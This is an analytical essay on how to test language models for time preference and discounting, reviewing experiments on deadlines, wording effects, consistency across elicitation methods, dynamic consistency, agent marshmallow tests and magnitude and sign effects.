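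Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' near-perfect scores to a crude heuristic of choosing the short option whenever the deadline is under ten years. The evidence is that the models almost never chose the ten-year option at any shorter deadline, but chose it about 99 percent of the time at ten years.

Correct reasoning would also produce that step. The later sum always arrived in ten years, so it first became available in time at the ten-year deadline, which is where the supposed cutoff lies. The experiment can't distinguish a model that checks delivery dates from one that has a fixed ten-year threshold. GPT-5.4's answers have nearly the same step, with 0 to 3 percent at shorter deadlines and 100 percent at ten years, yet the researchers describe GPT-5.4 as aware of the deadline and Claude Opus 4.7 as following a heuristic.

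They do acknowledge a similar problem with another rule, choosing the option whose date is nearest the deadline, which also predicts the right answer at one, two and five years. Changing the dates would separate all three rules. In the table below, the first row comes from the experiment and the rest are possible additions. The sooner option always pays in six months.

| Later sum arrives in | Deadline | Larger sum that arrives in time | Fixed ten-year cutoff | Nearest date |
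|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 years | Sooner | Sooner | Sooner |
| 10 years | 8 years | Sooner | Sooner | Later |
| 4 years | 5 years | Later | Sooner | Later |
| 15 years | 12 years | Sooner | Later | Later |

A model that checks delivery dates would choose the later sum only when it arrives in four years, while one with a fixed cutoff would choose it only when the deadline is twelve years.

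Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite one more result as support for the heuristic. With deadlines of twenty and fifty years, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 went back to choosing by position. But under a fixed cutoff they would have kept choosing the later sum, because both deadlines are above ten years. It seems more likely that the deadline determined the choice when it excluded an option, and that the models otherwise chose by position, as they did with no deadline. The ten-year deadline doesn't fit this explanation well, because it excludes nothing and the models still chose the later sum. Perhaps they did so because the deadline exactly matched the delivery date. Opus 4.7 didn't revert to choosing by position, and chose the later sum on at least 97 percent of the prompts with twenty- and fifty-year deadlines.

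Newer models have replaced the ones in this experiment (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, o3 and the two Gemini 2.5 models). Sonnet 4.6's position bias may not exist in its successors, so judging a current model would require rerunning the swaps.

### Dates and durations

People also respond differently to different wordings of the same delay, such as "in 30 days" and "on June 8" when today is May 9. In *The date/delay effect in intertemporal choice*, Keidel, Schröder and colleagues (2024) confirmed in 31 participants that discount rates fall when people see a date instead of a number of days. *Association of temporal discounting with transdiagnostic symptom dimensions* replicated the effect in 731 people, with a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect may occur because dates are a more complex format, so people take in the length of the wait more slowly.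 *Building a Bridge into the Future* includes this explanation in a model of choice.

No published study appears to have tested language models for this effect. Mráz and Shenk avoided the issue by giving delays in days where they could, because "in a year" has calendar associations.

A simple test would offer the model the same later sum "in 365 days", "in a year" and "on 7 October 2027", and state in every version that today is 7 October 2026. Otherwise the model would have to guess today's date to work out the delay in the third version, and could get it wrong. Suppose the model was indifferent between $100 now and $108 "in 365 days", but also between $100 now and $105 "on 7 October 2027". Its annual discount rate would be 8 percent when the delay was given in days and 5 percent when it was given as a date. Over ten years, those rates make $100 today equivalent to $216 and $163.

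### Repeating the same question

When two versions of a question get different answers, the tester needs to know whether the change of wording caused the difference or the model's answers would have varied anyway. Rios-Sialer and colleagues collected one answer per prompt, so chance could explain a single pair of differing answers in their data, but not a stability of 23 percent.

A model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. At zero, the model always produces its most likely next word, so repeating a question adds almost no information. Mráz and Shenk ran their main tests at zero. They then repeated their non-monetary questions at 0.8, with five answers per prompt, and got much the same averages.

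A model can give the same answer on every run without having a stable preference. One that always picks the second option, for example, will answer an identical prompt the same way a thousand times. A tester therefore needs to repeat each prompt to measure randomness and also swap the order of the options to measure position bias.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) repeatedly sampled nine open-weight models' preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most common answers settled quickly and remained stable when temperature, wording and order changed. Answers varied far more between models than within any one model. This is good evidence against the idea that language models' preferences are generally an artefact of layout. However, the study didn't test delayed rewards, and the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507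 show that the same model can give stable answers on one version of a task and answers that depend mainly on option position on another.

The remaining variation may have structure. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's repeated choices reflect a mix of several rankings of the options. For discounting, this would mean that a model applies a patient rule in some runs and an impatient one in others.

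The shape of the choice curve could reveal such a mixture. For example, a model might discount at 4 percent in half of its runs and at 15 percent in the rest. Offered $100 today or a larger sum in a year, it would never wait for $103, would wait half the time for anything from $105 to $114, and would always wait for $116. A model with a single noisy rule would instead wait gradually more often as the later sum increased. Fitting one smooth curve to the mixture would give a rate of about 10 percent, which the model never uses.

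### Choosing and stating an amount

In all of the checks so far, the model picks one of two options. A tester could also ask it to name the sum in a year that would be exactly as good as $100 today. Procedure invariance means that the two methods give consistent results. If the model answers $115, it should take $100 today over $110 in a year, but wait for $120.

Mazyaki and colleagues print a conversation in which a model worked through a list of choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a shrinking sum in one week. It switched to the later payment when the sooner one fell from 17 cents to 16. If the switch reflects a preference, the same model should give an amount between 16 and 17 cents when asked what sum in one week is worth as much as 20 cents in four weeks.

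Even two methods based on choices can give different discount rates. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on the same 27 questionnaire items in two ways. Its fixed answers gave a discount rate k of 0.0025 per day, but searching for the sum at which it switched gave a median k of 0.018. A reward would lose half its value after 400 days by the first method and after 56 days by the second.

The answer can also depend on which part of the output the tester reads. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had Qwen3-4B play a patient in treatment for heroin use and choose between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. Its written reasoning favored the $47 both when the larger sum was $924 and when it was $925, but its final word changed from "now" at $924 to "later" at $925.

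The closest evidence comparing choosing with naming an amount concerns gambles. In a classic finding from the 1970s, people chose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one but priced the unlikely one higher. An informally published experiment repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models chose between 28 pairs of gambles and, in separate conversations, set a selling price for each gamble.

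Let c be the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and v the share in which its prices rank the safer gamble higher. If the runs are independent, the two methods disagree with probability:

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

With c = 0.80 and v = 0.35, that is 59 percent. Across the four models, the average fell from 48.4 percent at the lowest reasoning settings to 30.7 percent at the highest, which is still a large gap. Most of the disagreements went in the same direction as people's.

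Part of that gap could be noise. If c and v were both 0.50, the formula would give 50 percent even though the methods matched perfectly. The methods must disagree by at least the difference between c and v, which averaged 27.1 percent at the highest settings. Even that difference doesn't prove that preferences changed. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that one stable preference can produce different shares under two methods if one method is noisier. Their basic requirement is that both shares fall on the same side of one half. For example, a model with c = 0.80 passes if v = 0.60 but fails if v = 0.35.

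This distinction matters a great deal for the human evidence. O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined hundreds of experiments and found that 80 to 90 percent were consistent with stable preferences. When they used data linking each person's choices to that person's own valuations, and made stronger assumptions about the noise, they rejected stability in about 80 percent of their groupings, and the deviations had no consistent direction. Language models are easier to test in this respect because a tester can put the same question to the same model hundreds of times in fresh conversations and measure both shares directly, without pooling answers from different people.

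Answers to two questions that both ask for an amount can also conflict. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a description of a user's tastes. They asked the models for the most the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room, and for the price change that would make the user indifferent between two offers. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $400 for one flight and $500 for another, priced at $360 and $420. The user would gain $40 from the first and $80 from the second, so the two would be equally good if the second cost $40 more. If the model gives $90 as that price increase, its answers are inconsistent.

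Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. In 42 to 88 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model, the averages differed by more than sampling noise could explain. In 2 to 12.5 percent of cases, the difference changed which offer ranked higher. Averaging more runs would not remove these conflicts, because the averages themselves disagree.

Both designs would work for delayed payments, though no published study appears to have used them that way. A tester could ask a model to choose between $100 today and $110 in a year, and separately ask what sum in a year is as good as $100 today. If the model chooses the $110 on 80 percent of runs but usually names a sum above $110, it fails O'Donoghue and colleagues' basic requirement.

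Stated amounts also allow a check that works for any discount function. If a model's answers put $100 today equal to $105 in one year, and $105 in one year equal to $130 in five years, they should also put $100 today equal to $130 in five years.

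## Does the choice survive the passage of time?

Every check so far tests the model at a single moment, but people often revisit long-term decisions. Someone who asks a chatbot this year whether to leave a bonus invested may ask again when the money becomes available. Advice to wait does little good if the same model then recommends cashing out.

### Three questions about one pair of payments

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse. The difference shows up in three questions about a payment of $100 and a payment of $120 a year later:

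| Question | When the tester asks it | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Today | $100 in five years, or $120 in six |
| Immediate | Today | $100 now, or $120 in a year |
| Follow-up | Five years from now | $100 now, or $120 in a year |

Stationarity means that the planning and immediate answers match, so moving both dates five years away doesn't change the choice. Time invariance means that the immediate and follow-up answers match, so the chooser makes the same choice between now and a year from now whatever the calendar date. Dynamic consistency, which Halevy calls time consistency, means that the planning and follow-up answers match, so in five years the chooser still wants what they planned today.

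Any two of these properties imply the third. If the planning answer matches the immediate answer, and the immediate answer matches the follow-up answer, then the planning and follow-up answers must match too. The same reasoning works from either of the other two pairs. It also means that nobody can fail exactly one property on these questions. Either all three answers agree, or one differs from the other two and breaks two of the matches:

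| Answer that differs | Property that still holds | A chooser like this |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Time invariance | Plans to be patient but always takes money that is available now |
| Follow-up | Stationarity | Becomes less patient over the five years |
| Immediate | Dynamic consistency | Has an urgent bill this week and will have none in five years |

A tester who moves both dates within one prompt asks only the planning and immediate questions, and so tests only stationarity. If the answers differ, the chooser could be either the person who abandons plans or the person with the urgent bill. Even if the answers match, the chooser could still change their mind later.

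These cases are common among people. In Halevy's experiments, at least half of the subjects were dynamically consistent, but only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences. If 50 people in a group of 100 were consistent, a stationarity test would misclassify about 12 of them and about 25 of the inconsistent people. Halevy concludes that his results challenge the view that present bias is the main source of inconsistent choices.

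Stationarity is also the hardest of the three to defend as a requirement. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that dynamic consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none, because people can violate it without ever disagreeing with their future selves. A failure of stationarity is therefore a reason to ask the follow-up question, but it doesn't show incoherence by itself.

### How a reversal defeats a plan

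The chooser who abandons plans is the one who worries economists. Suppose a quasi-hyperbolic chooser has β = 0.8 and δ = 0.95:

| Question | Value of the $100 | Value of the $120 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | $100 | 0.8 × 0.95 × 120 = $91.20 | $100 |
| Planning | 0.8 × 0.95⁵ × 100 = $61.90 | 0.8 × 0.95⁶ × 120 = $70.57 | $120 |
| Follow-up | $100 | $91.20 | $100 |

The chooser plans to wait for the $120 but takes the $100 when it becomes available, even though only the date has changed. While both payments are in the future, the penalty β applies to both, so it cancels out. In five years, it applies only to the $120.

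Cheung credits the economist Robert Strotz with observing in 1955 that any discount function other than the exponential may lead to such changes of mind. A chooser who changes their mind this way works against their own plans. Today, they would pay $1 to swap a claim on the $100 for a claim on the $120. In five years, they would swap back and end up with the claim they started with, minus the dollar.

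David Laibson, who brought the quasi-hyperbolic function into behavioural economics, pointed out in 1997 that such people have a reason to limit their own future choices. The chooser in this example would pay up to $8.67 today (the difference between $70.57 and $61.90) for a contract that removed the option of taking the $100.

This chooser waits for anything above $105.26 if both payments are in the future, but only for more than $131.58 if the $100 is available immediately, so the reversal appears only for amounts between the two. A tester who offered $104 or $140 would see the same answer to all three questions and could wrongly conclude that the chooser's plans were stable. The tester therefore needs to vary the later sum here too.

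When the preference reverses depends on the shape of the discount function. Cheung notes that a quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches only when the sooner reward is available immediately, whereas a hyperbolic chooser can switch earlier. With k = 0.25 per year, a hyperbolic chooser prefers the $120 until the $100 is one year away, and the $100 from then on. Asking about the same two payments five years, two years, six months and zero days ahead would distinguish the two types of chooser.

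### What a hyperbolic fit leaves open

*Utility Engineering* fitted a hyperbolic curve to GPT-4o's choices between an immediate sum and a delayed one. Concluding from this fit that GPT-4o abandons its plans requires two further assumptions.

One is that the model would apply the same weights when both payments are in the future. The decline in its rate might instead depend on the length of the wait between the payments. Suppose a chooser wants 10 percent for any one-year wait but only 5 percent a year for any five-year wait, whenever the wait begins. Choices between money today and money later would give weights of 0.91 at one year and 0.78 at five, which looks like a declining rate. But the chooser would take $100 over $108 a year later whether the $100 was available now or in five years, because both choices involve a one-year wait.

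The other assumption is time invariance. An adviser could use a hyperbolic function but count delays from 1 January 2026, whatever the date of the conversation. The weight on each calendar date would then stay the same, so the adviser would never abandon a plan.

Time invariance can hold trivially for a language model. If the prompt mentions only delays, the immediate and follow-up questions are the same text, so the same model in a new conversation has no information that could lead it to treat them differently. In that setting, a model that fails stationarity will also reverse its planned choices.

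In actual use, chatbots often receive the current date in hidden instructions, and some can draw on earlier conversations, so a record of the plan might lead the model to stick to it. The developer will also probably have replaced the model within five years. The user could then see a reversal even if both models are consistent, because one is patient and the other impatient.

### Declining rates without a change of mind

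Ericson and Laibson's point about promises of uncertain risk is easier to see with numbers. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an employer is sound and will never default, and a 50 percent chance that it is shaky and has a 20 percent risk of failing each year. A perfectly patient worker who cares only about the expected payment would choose as follows:

- Between $100 now and $108 in a year, the worker takes the $100, because the later payment has a 90 percent chance of arriving and is worth $97.20.
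- Between $100 in five years and $108 in six, the worker plans to wait, because the two payments are worth $66.38 and $68.16.
- If the employer is still paying its debts after five years, it is probably sound. The $108 now has a 95 percent chance of arriving and is worth $102.67, so the worker still waits.

This worker fails stationarity and time invariance but is dynamically consistent. In 1998, Peter Sozou showed that uncertainty of this kind can produce exactly the hyperbolic function. Let λ be the yearly risk that a promise fails, so that the promise survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). If the chooser's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the expected chance of survival is:

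∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1 / (1 + kt)

The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about interest rates. Suppose the long-run rate will be either 1 or 7 percent, with equal probability. The right procedure is to average the discount weights, not the rates. Over one year this gives an effective rate of about 4 percent, but over a century it gives only 1.7 percent. At 7 percent the weight after a century is close to zero, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1 percent case.

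Given these arguments, anyone testing a model without memory could mistake missing information for a reversal. Suppose the model reasons like the worker and plans to wait. The tester then opens a new conversation, says that five years have passed, and offers $100 now or $108 in a year. Unless the prompt mentions that the employer has paid reliably, the model will go back to its original 50 percent estimate and take the $100 instead of waiting as planned.

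A prompt can rule out both explanations. It could specify that both payments are certain, or that each promise has a known 2 percent risk of failing every year. A known, constant risk gives a weight of 0.98^t, which is exponential. The prompt could also fix the interest rate at 4 percent for the whole period. If the model still reverses its choice, neither kind of uncertainty can explain the reversal, provided the model treats the prompt's conditions as true.

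Millner (2018) points out that dynamic consistency doesn't require time invariance, and that the difference matters when members of a group have different discount rates. Suppose a town council gives equal weight to two members with yearly discount factors of 0.95 and 0.75. Today it would take $100 now over $115 in a year, but would choose $115 in six years over $100 in five. If it gives the members equal weight again in five years, it will take the $100 and abandon its plan. If it instead keeps the weights implied by today's plan, the patient member will count for about 77 percent of the decision by then, and the council will wait. A model advising the council could reasonably use either method, so the prompt should specify which the council wants.

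### Simulating the passage of time

Testing dynamic consistency in people requires asking them to choose again later. Cheung describes this longitudinal design as a more direct test of present bias than moving both dates in one session, but harder to organise because some participants drop out. With a language model, a tester can simulate the delay in seconds.

The simplest method is to change the stated date. One conversation begins "Today is 7 October 2026" and offers $100 on 7 October 2031 or $120 on 7 October 2032. A separate conversation begins "Today is 7 October 2031" and offers the same two payments. Inflation between now and 2031 can't explain a different choice, because both conversations concern the same dollars on the same dates. The model might still assume different interest rates in the two conversations, so the prompt should state the rate. It should also state that the user's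 income and needs are unchanged.

A tester can also continue the same conversation, telling the model that five years have passed and that the $100 is now available. This is closer to how a returning user would talk to a chatbot with memory. But the model can see its earlier answer and may repeat it just to be consistent. To check for this, the tester can edit the transcript so that the model appears to have planned to take the $100. If the model follows both its real plan and the planted one 95 percent of the time, it is deferring to the transcript, and the result gives no evidence that it prefers the $120.

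The most elaborate method runs the model as an agent through a series of steps and lets it stop at any of them. The wait takes the form of a growing record of the agent's actions. This resembles long-running work more closely than a stated date does, but it makes the cause of a change in the agent's choice harder to identify. By the fifteenth step, the remaining wait is shorter, the transcript is longer, and the agent has had fifteen chances to make a mistake.

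### The shifted-date test

An early large test included only the planning and immediate questions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hyperbolic discounting, with 1,000 test cases per bias set in management scenarios. One version of the discounting question offered the smaller reward immediately, and the other placed both rewards far in the future. The model could reason freely before rating its preference on a seven-point scale, and the researchers reversed the order of the answer options in a random half of the tests.

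Scores could range from −1 to 1. A positive score meant that the model leaned more toward the larger reward when both rewards were distant. The average was 0.24. Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, scored 0.80, GPT-4o scored 0.22 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.03. All of these models are now obsolete, so the design is more interesting than the ranking.

In its usual form, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so it doesn't show how often a model reversed its choice. Moving from 6 to 3 crosses the midpoint of the scale, while moving from 2 to 1 means the model favours the same option both times, yet both moves give a score of 0.5.

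Even an exponential chooser could get a positive score. Someone who discounts at 30 percent a year values $120 in a year at $92.31 today, so they prefer $100 now by $7.69. When both payments are five years further away, they still prefer the $100, but by only $2.07 in today's value. If they report a strong preference in the first case and a mild one in the second, the test counts the change as hyperbolic discounting. Asking only which payment they prefer, and varying the later sum, would avoid this.

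A score near zero isn't necessarily good either. The smallest Llama model scored 0.00, but across the whole benchmark it failed to choose an option in a third of the test cases. Malberg and colleagues suspect its apparent lack of bias reflects poor reasoning.

### Accepting or refusing a job

Some decisions about waiting have no fixed later payment. An unemployed worker who turns down a job is waiting for a better offer that may never come. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff working paper, used this problem to estimate how patient eight open-weight models are.

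In the prompt, the model is an unemployed worker who receives a fixed benefit and one job offer each day. Accepting an offer means earning that wage every day for life. The prompt also gives the average offer, how much offers vary, and a constant daily risk of death. The researchers vary the offered wage to find the reservation wage, the lowest wage the model accepts.

A patient worker holds out for more. Let b be the daily benefit, w the reservation wage, w′ tomorrow's offer, and q the weight on tomorrow's income relative to today's, including the risk of death. At the reservation wage, the cost of refusing equals the expected gain:

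w − b = q / (1 − q) × E[max(w′ − w, 0)]

Suppose the benefit is $100 a day and each new offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200. Refusing a $150 job costs the worker $50 today and gives a one-in-two chance of a job tomorrow that pays $50 a day more. If the worker is indifferent between accepting and refusing, then 50 = q / (1 − q) × 25, so q is about 0.67. A worker with q = 0.99 would refuse anything below $198.

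For most models, the implied discount factors averaged between 0.2 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 for the same model and wording. At a factor of 0.8 per day, a dollar ten days away is worth 11 cents. An adviser who discounted the future this steeply seems very unlikely to give usable advice about savings. *EconEvals* found discount rates of a few percent a year in most of the models it tested, which were different from these.

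A rule of thumb is a more likely explanation. The reservation wages, typically around 200, moved by 24 to 48 when the average offer rose by one standard deviation. When the stated risk of death rose by one standard deviation, seven of the eight models' reservation wages moved by less than 2, and the eighth's rose, although a greater risk of death should make a worker less choosy. This is the pattern we would expect from a model that compares each offer with the average and gives little weight to the future, although even a perfect reasoner would barely respond to the risks if they were all small.

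The wording of the problem also changed the estimates. Cook and colleagues wrote a version with the same mathematical structure about selling a financial asset that pays a dividend. Compared with that version, the job-search wording raised the estimated discount factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. They suggest that the models may recognise the job-search problem from economics texts.

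Some answers fit no discount factor. Nearly every model sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which leaves the worker poorer every day from then on. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost every offer. Google's Gemma 3 nearly always had a clear reservation wage, but a discount factor could explain only 874 of its 1,080 reservation wages, and 324 of 758 for the reasoning version of Phi 4.

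No time passes in this experiment, since each prompt describes a single day. One more question could make it a test of dynamic consistency. The tester would ask the model today for the lowest wage it would accept a week from now, then move the date forward a week and make offers on either side of that wage. A present-biased model would name one wage today but accept a lower one when the week arrived. Because the daily risk of death is constant and the prompt states how offers are distributed, the model would have no new information to justify accepting less.

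### Twenty minutes with a marshmallow

Time does pass in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), which adapts the Stanford marshmallow test from children to language-model agents. Each agent could eat one marshmallow at any time or receive two if it waited 20 minutes. At each one-minute step, the agent had to answer "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". The researchers ran 84,540 trials with eight models, varying the agent's assigned age, its craving for marshmallows, whether it saw other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

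They report that 17.6 percent of agents claimed the single marshmallow. The raw count, 14,025 claims, is 16.6 percent of the trials, so the published figure may be an average across conditions. About 6 percent of agents claimed at the first step. These agents may simply be impatient, since a high enough discount rate makes one marshmallow now worth more than two in 20 minutes.

Agents that wait at first and later claim the single marshmallow are harder to explain. Let D be any discount function that falls with delay. An agent that waits at the first step must value two marshmallows in 20 minutes at least as much as one now, so 2 × D(20) is at least 1. Fifteen minutes later, the reward is five minutes away. Since D(5) is greater than D(20), 2 × D(5) is greater than 1, and the agent should be even more willing to wait. Exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discount functions all fall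 with delay, so an agent using any of them would not give up at that point.

Present bias doesn't explain this case, even though it usually explains giving in to temptation. In the $100 and $120 example, the sooner payment was initially in the future and became tempting when it became available. Here, the single marshmallow is available from the start, so a present-biased agent would have the strongest reason to eat it at the first step, when the wait for the second one is longest.

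The number of late claims is uncertain. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the unsuccessful agents claimed at a median of about 17 minutes, but this conflicts with their other figures. Agents deferred for 16.47 steps on average, and the 82.4 percent who never claimed account for nearly all of that. Even if a full wait counts as 19 steps, the rest deferred for only about five steps on average, so most claims must have come early. But the transcripts include claims in the last six minutes, and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, became more likely to claim toward the end.

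Random error could account for many of the late claims. After the first step, an error rate of 0.7 percent per step would produce the reported total. But errors at a constant rate wouldn't become more frequent near the end, and if agents made more errors when the choice was close, errors should become rarer as the remaining wait shrank. The late rise couldn't come from impatient agents dropping out either, because the remaining agents would be more patient. Simple noise is therefore a reasonable explanation for GPT-4o-mini, which had only 15 classified claims, but not for Llama-3.1-8B or Devstral-Small.

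The assigned personas explain much more. Compared with an agent playing an adult, an agent playing a child had 8.65 times the odds of claiming at any given step, and one playing a senior had 5.6 times the odds. An agent told that it craved marshmallows had about four times the odds of one with no such instruction. When the researchers removed the personas, almost every agent waited the full 20 minutes. A model that plays an impulsive child convincingly is following its instructions, so these early claims are poor evidence about how the model itself weighs the future.

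Of the explanations agents wrote for claims in the first six minutes, 43 percent cited impulse or craving. For claims in the last six minutes, 16 percent did, while the share citing fatigue reached 20 percent. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models are probably reproducing the way people describe self-control, and don't suggest that the models get tired. Even real fatigue wouldn't justify a late claim if the agent had expected it. If an agent knows how unpleasant each minute of waiting will be, the total still to come is greatest at the start, so an agent that accepted it then should also accept the smaller remainder. To justify a late claim, the agent would need to find that waiting was worse than it had expected.

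People who don't know how long a wait will be sometimes have a good reason to give up late. Someone who has waited 40 minutes for a bus may reasonably conclude that it isn't coming. But these agents had the rule from the start and received a running count, such as "Minute 1 of 20 has passed". They could still misunderstand the rule, and Bogdanov and colleagues attributed 1.6 percent of the classified claims to confusion about the rules, mostly in the late stages. An agent that thought it had already won might also have announced that it was eating its reward, which the experiment would have recorded as giving up.

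A control without the history would help identify the cause. The tester could open a new conversation with the same persona and offer one marshmallow now or two in five minutes. The remaining wait would be the same as at minute 15, but the agent would have no record of having waited. If Llama-3.1-8B nearly always waited in the new conversation but often took the one marshmallow at minute 15 of the original experiment, the transcript would have changed its choice, and a discount function based only on delay could not predict both answers.

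## Size and sign: small and large sums, gains and losses

The discount functions tested so far depend only on delay. A chooser who applied one of them directly to money would show the same discount rate for $10 as for $10,000, and the same rate for losses as for gains. People's rates vary with both the size of the sum and whether it is a gain or a loss. This variation isn't always incoherent, because someone who discounts wellbeing at a constant rate can have good reasons to treat small and large sums of money differently.

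### What people do

The magnitude effect, which Richard Thaler documented in 1981, is the tendency to discount larger amounts at a lower rate than smaller ones. In *Exponential discounting anomalies*, Collins gives the median sums that some of Thaler's respondents wanted in place of $15 today: $30 in three months, $60 in a year and $100 in three years. (The one-year answer of $50 quoted earlier comes from a version with different delays.) Going from $15 to $60 in a year is a return of 300 percent, or 139 percent with continuous compounding, since ln(60 / 15) = 1.39. Someone who applied the same rate to $3,000 would want at least $12,000 in a year and would turn down $11,000, but Thaler found that rates were lower for larger sums.

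The sign effect is the tendency to discount losses at a lower rate than gains. *Temporal Discounting of Losses* illustrates it with a choice between $5 today and $5 in a year. Almost everyone would rather receive the money today, but some people would also rather lose it today, even though anyone with a positive discount rate should put the loss off.

People want more money to delay a gain they already expect than they would give up to bring it forward by the same interval. George Loewenstein described this delay/speed-up asymmetry in 1988. Suppose someone due $100 today wants $130 to wait a year, but would accept $115 today if they were instead due $130 in a year. The first answer implies a rate of 30 percent and the second 13 percent. Offered $100 today or $120 in a year, this person would keep whichever payment they were already expecting. One explanation is that people think first of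 reasons to keep the default.

Loewenstein and Prelec (1992), in *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice*, listed patterns that standard discounting can't explain and proposed a model that accounts for these three. Later evidence is less consistent. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2011) tested a representative sample of adult Danes and found a much smaller magnitude effect than researchers typically claim. The effect disappeared when they included choices in which both payments were in the future. *The Unified Tradeoff Model* (2023) notes reports of choices about losses that contradict every earlier model in which people compare amounts and dates directly. Testers therefore have no settled human pattern to compare a language model with, especially for losses.

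### Coherent reasons for the rate to vary

A discount rate inferred from money equals the rate on wellbeing only if wellbeing rises in proportion to money and waiting has no other disadvantage. To see how the two rates can otherwise differ, suppose a chooser always discounts wellbeing at 5 percent a year, so the discount factor for a one-year delay is D = 1 / 1.05.

Suppose that any payment that isn't immediate brings a fixed amount of trouble, worth C dollars today, because the chooser has to keep track of it. The chooser is indifferent between receiving x now and y in a year when

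x = D × y − C, which gives y / x = (1 + C / x) / D

The smaller the sum, the more C matters, so the inferred rate falls as x grows. Putting off a bill also brings trouble, and there it counts in favour of paying now:

y / x = (1 − C / x) / D

Diminishing returns have a different effect. Let u be the wellbeing that the chooser gets from spending, and c the amount they would spend anyway in each period. The chooser is then indifferent when

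u(c + x) − u(c) = D × [u(c + y) − u(c)]

For bills, x and y are negative. The table shows the rates a tester would infer if C were $2, and if u were logarithmic and c were $2,000.

| Sum today | Fixed cost, receiving | Fixed cost, paying | Diminishing returns, receiving | Diminishing returns, paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 26.0% | −16.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| $100 | 7.1% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 4.9% |
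| $1,000 | 5.2% | 4.8% | 6.1% | 3.4% |

The fixed cost alone produces both a magnitude effect for gains and a sign effect. The negative rate also makes sense, because this chooser would rather pay $10 today than $8.50 in a year, like someone who settles a small bill to get it off their list. But for payments the rate rises with size, the reverse of the magnitude effect.

*A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time* (2013) predicts the same combination for a different reason. In its model, the chooser compares each option with an estimate of the rewards available in the meantime. If that estimate is positive, the discount rate falls as gains get larger and rises as losses get larger, and the chooser discounts gains more steeply than losses.

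A fixed cost would also explain why the effect vanished in the Danish study. If both payments are in the future, the chooser has to keep track of the payment whichever one they pick, so C cancels out, but diminishing returns don't.

Diminishing returns also make the discount rate on gains rise with the size of the sum, which is the opposite of the human pattern. For curvature to produce the human pattern, doubling a sum would have to matter more when the sum is large. That could happen if $15 and $30 both seem like lunch money, while $6,000 buys a car and $3,000 doesn't. Ordinary diminishing returns do produce a sign effect, but in this example it is large only for the $1,000 sum.

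Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, can't produce a sign effect by itself. If every loss counts double, the sooner and later bills both count double, and the factor cancels when they are compared. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that eight of nine models expected gains to feel stronger than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £0.20 to £2 roughly four times as intensely as losses of that size. This difference in scale also doesn't predict how the model would choose between two losses on different dates, because only a difference in curvature would affect that choice.

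In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B with written reasoning valued money in gambles almost in proportion to the amount and showed little loss aversion. If its discount rate turned out to vary with the size of the stakes, curvature in how it values money would probably not be the cause.

A borrowing limit can also produce a magnitude effect. Suppose a user has $500 of bills due today, no savings, and no way to borrow at less than 30 percent, while spare money earns 4 percent. Receiving $100 today saves the user from repaying $130 next year, so the rate on $100 is 30 percent. If the user receives $5,000 today, the first $500 is worth $650 next year and the rest is worth $4,680. The user should be willing to wait a year for anything above $5,330, a rate of 6.6 percent. But if the user faced an extra $5,000 bill, they would have to borrow all of it, so they should be willing to pay up to 30 percent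 more to postpone it for a year. A borrowing limit can make someone discount large losses more steeply than large gains, the opposite of the human sign effect.

Risk is a weaker explanation for why people discount large sums less than small ones. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) cites evidence that higher stakes make people more averse to stated risks but less averse to delay. If people discounted later payments only because the payments might never arrive, higher stakes should make them less willing to wait. The paper cautions that this contrast doesn't rule out a link between how people think about risk and delay.

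### When the variation is incoherent

All of these explanations depend on a difference between the two choices, such as the trouble involved or the user's need for cash. They can't justify different answers from a model when only the description changes and every dollar still arrives on the same date.

Suppose a chooser discounts $100 at 10 percent a year and $1,000 at 5 percent. They hold ten vouchers and can exchange each for $100 today or $107 in a year. If they consider the vouchers one at a time, they take $100 for each and end up with $1,000 today, but if they consider all ten together, they wait for $1,070. Both the one-at-a-time prompt and the all-together prompt should mention all ten vouchers and say the money will arrive in a single transfer, because the trouble of tracking ten separate payments might otherwise justify taking the money now.

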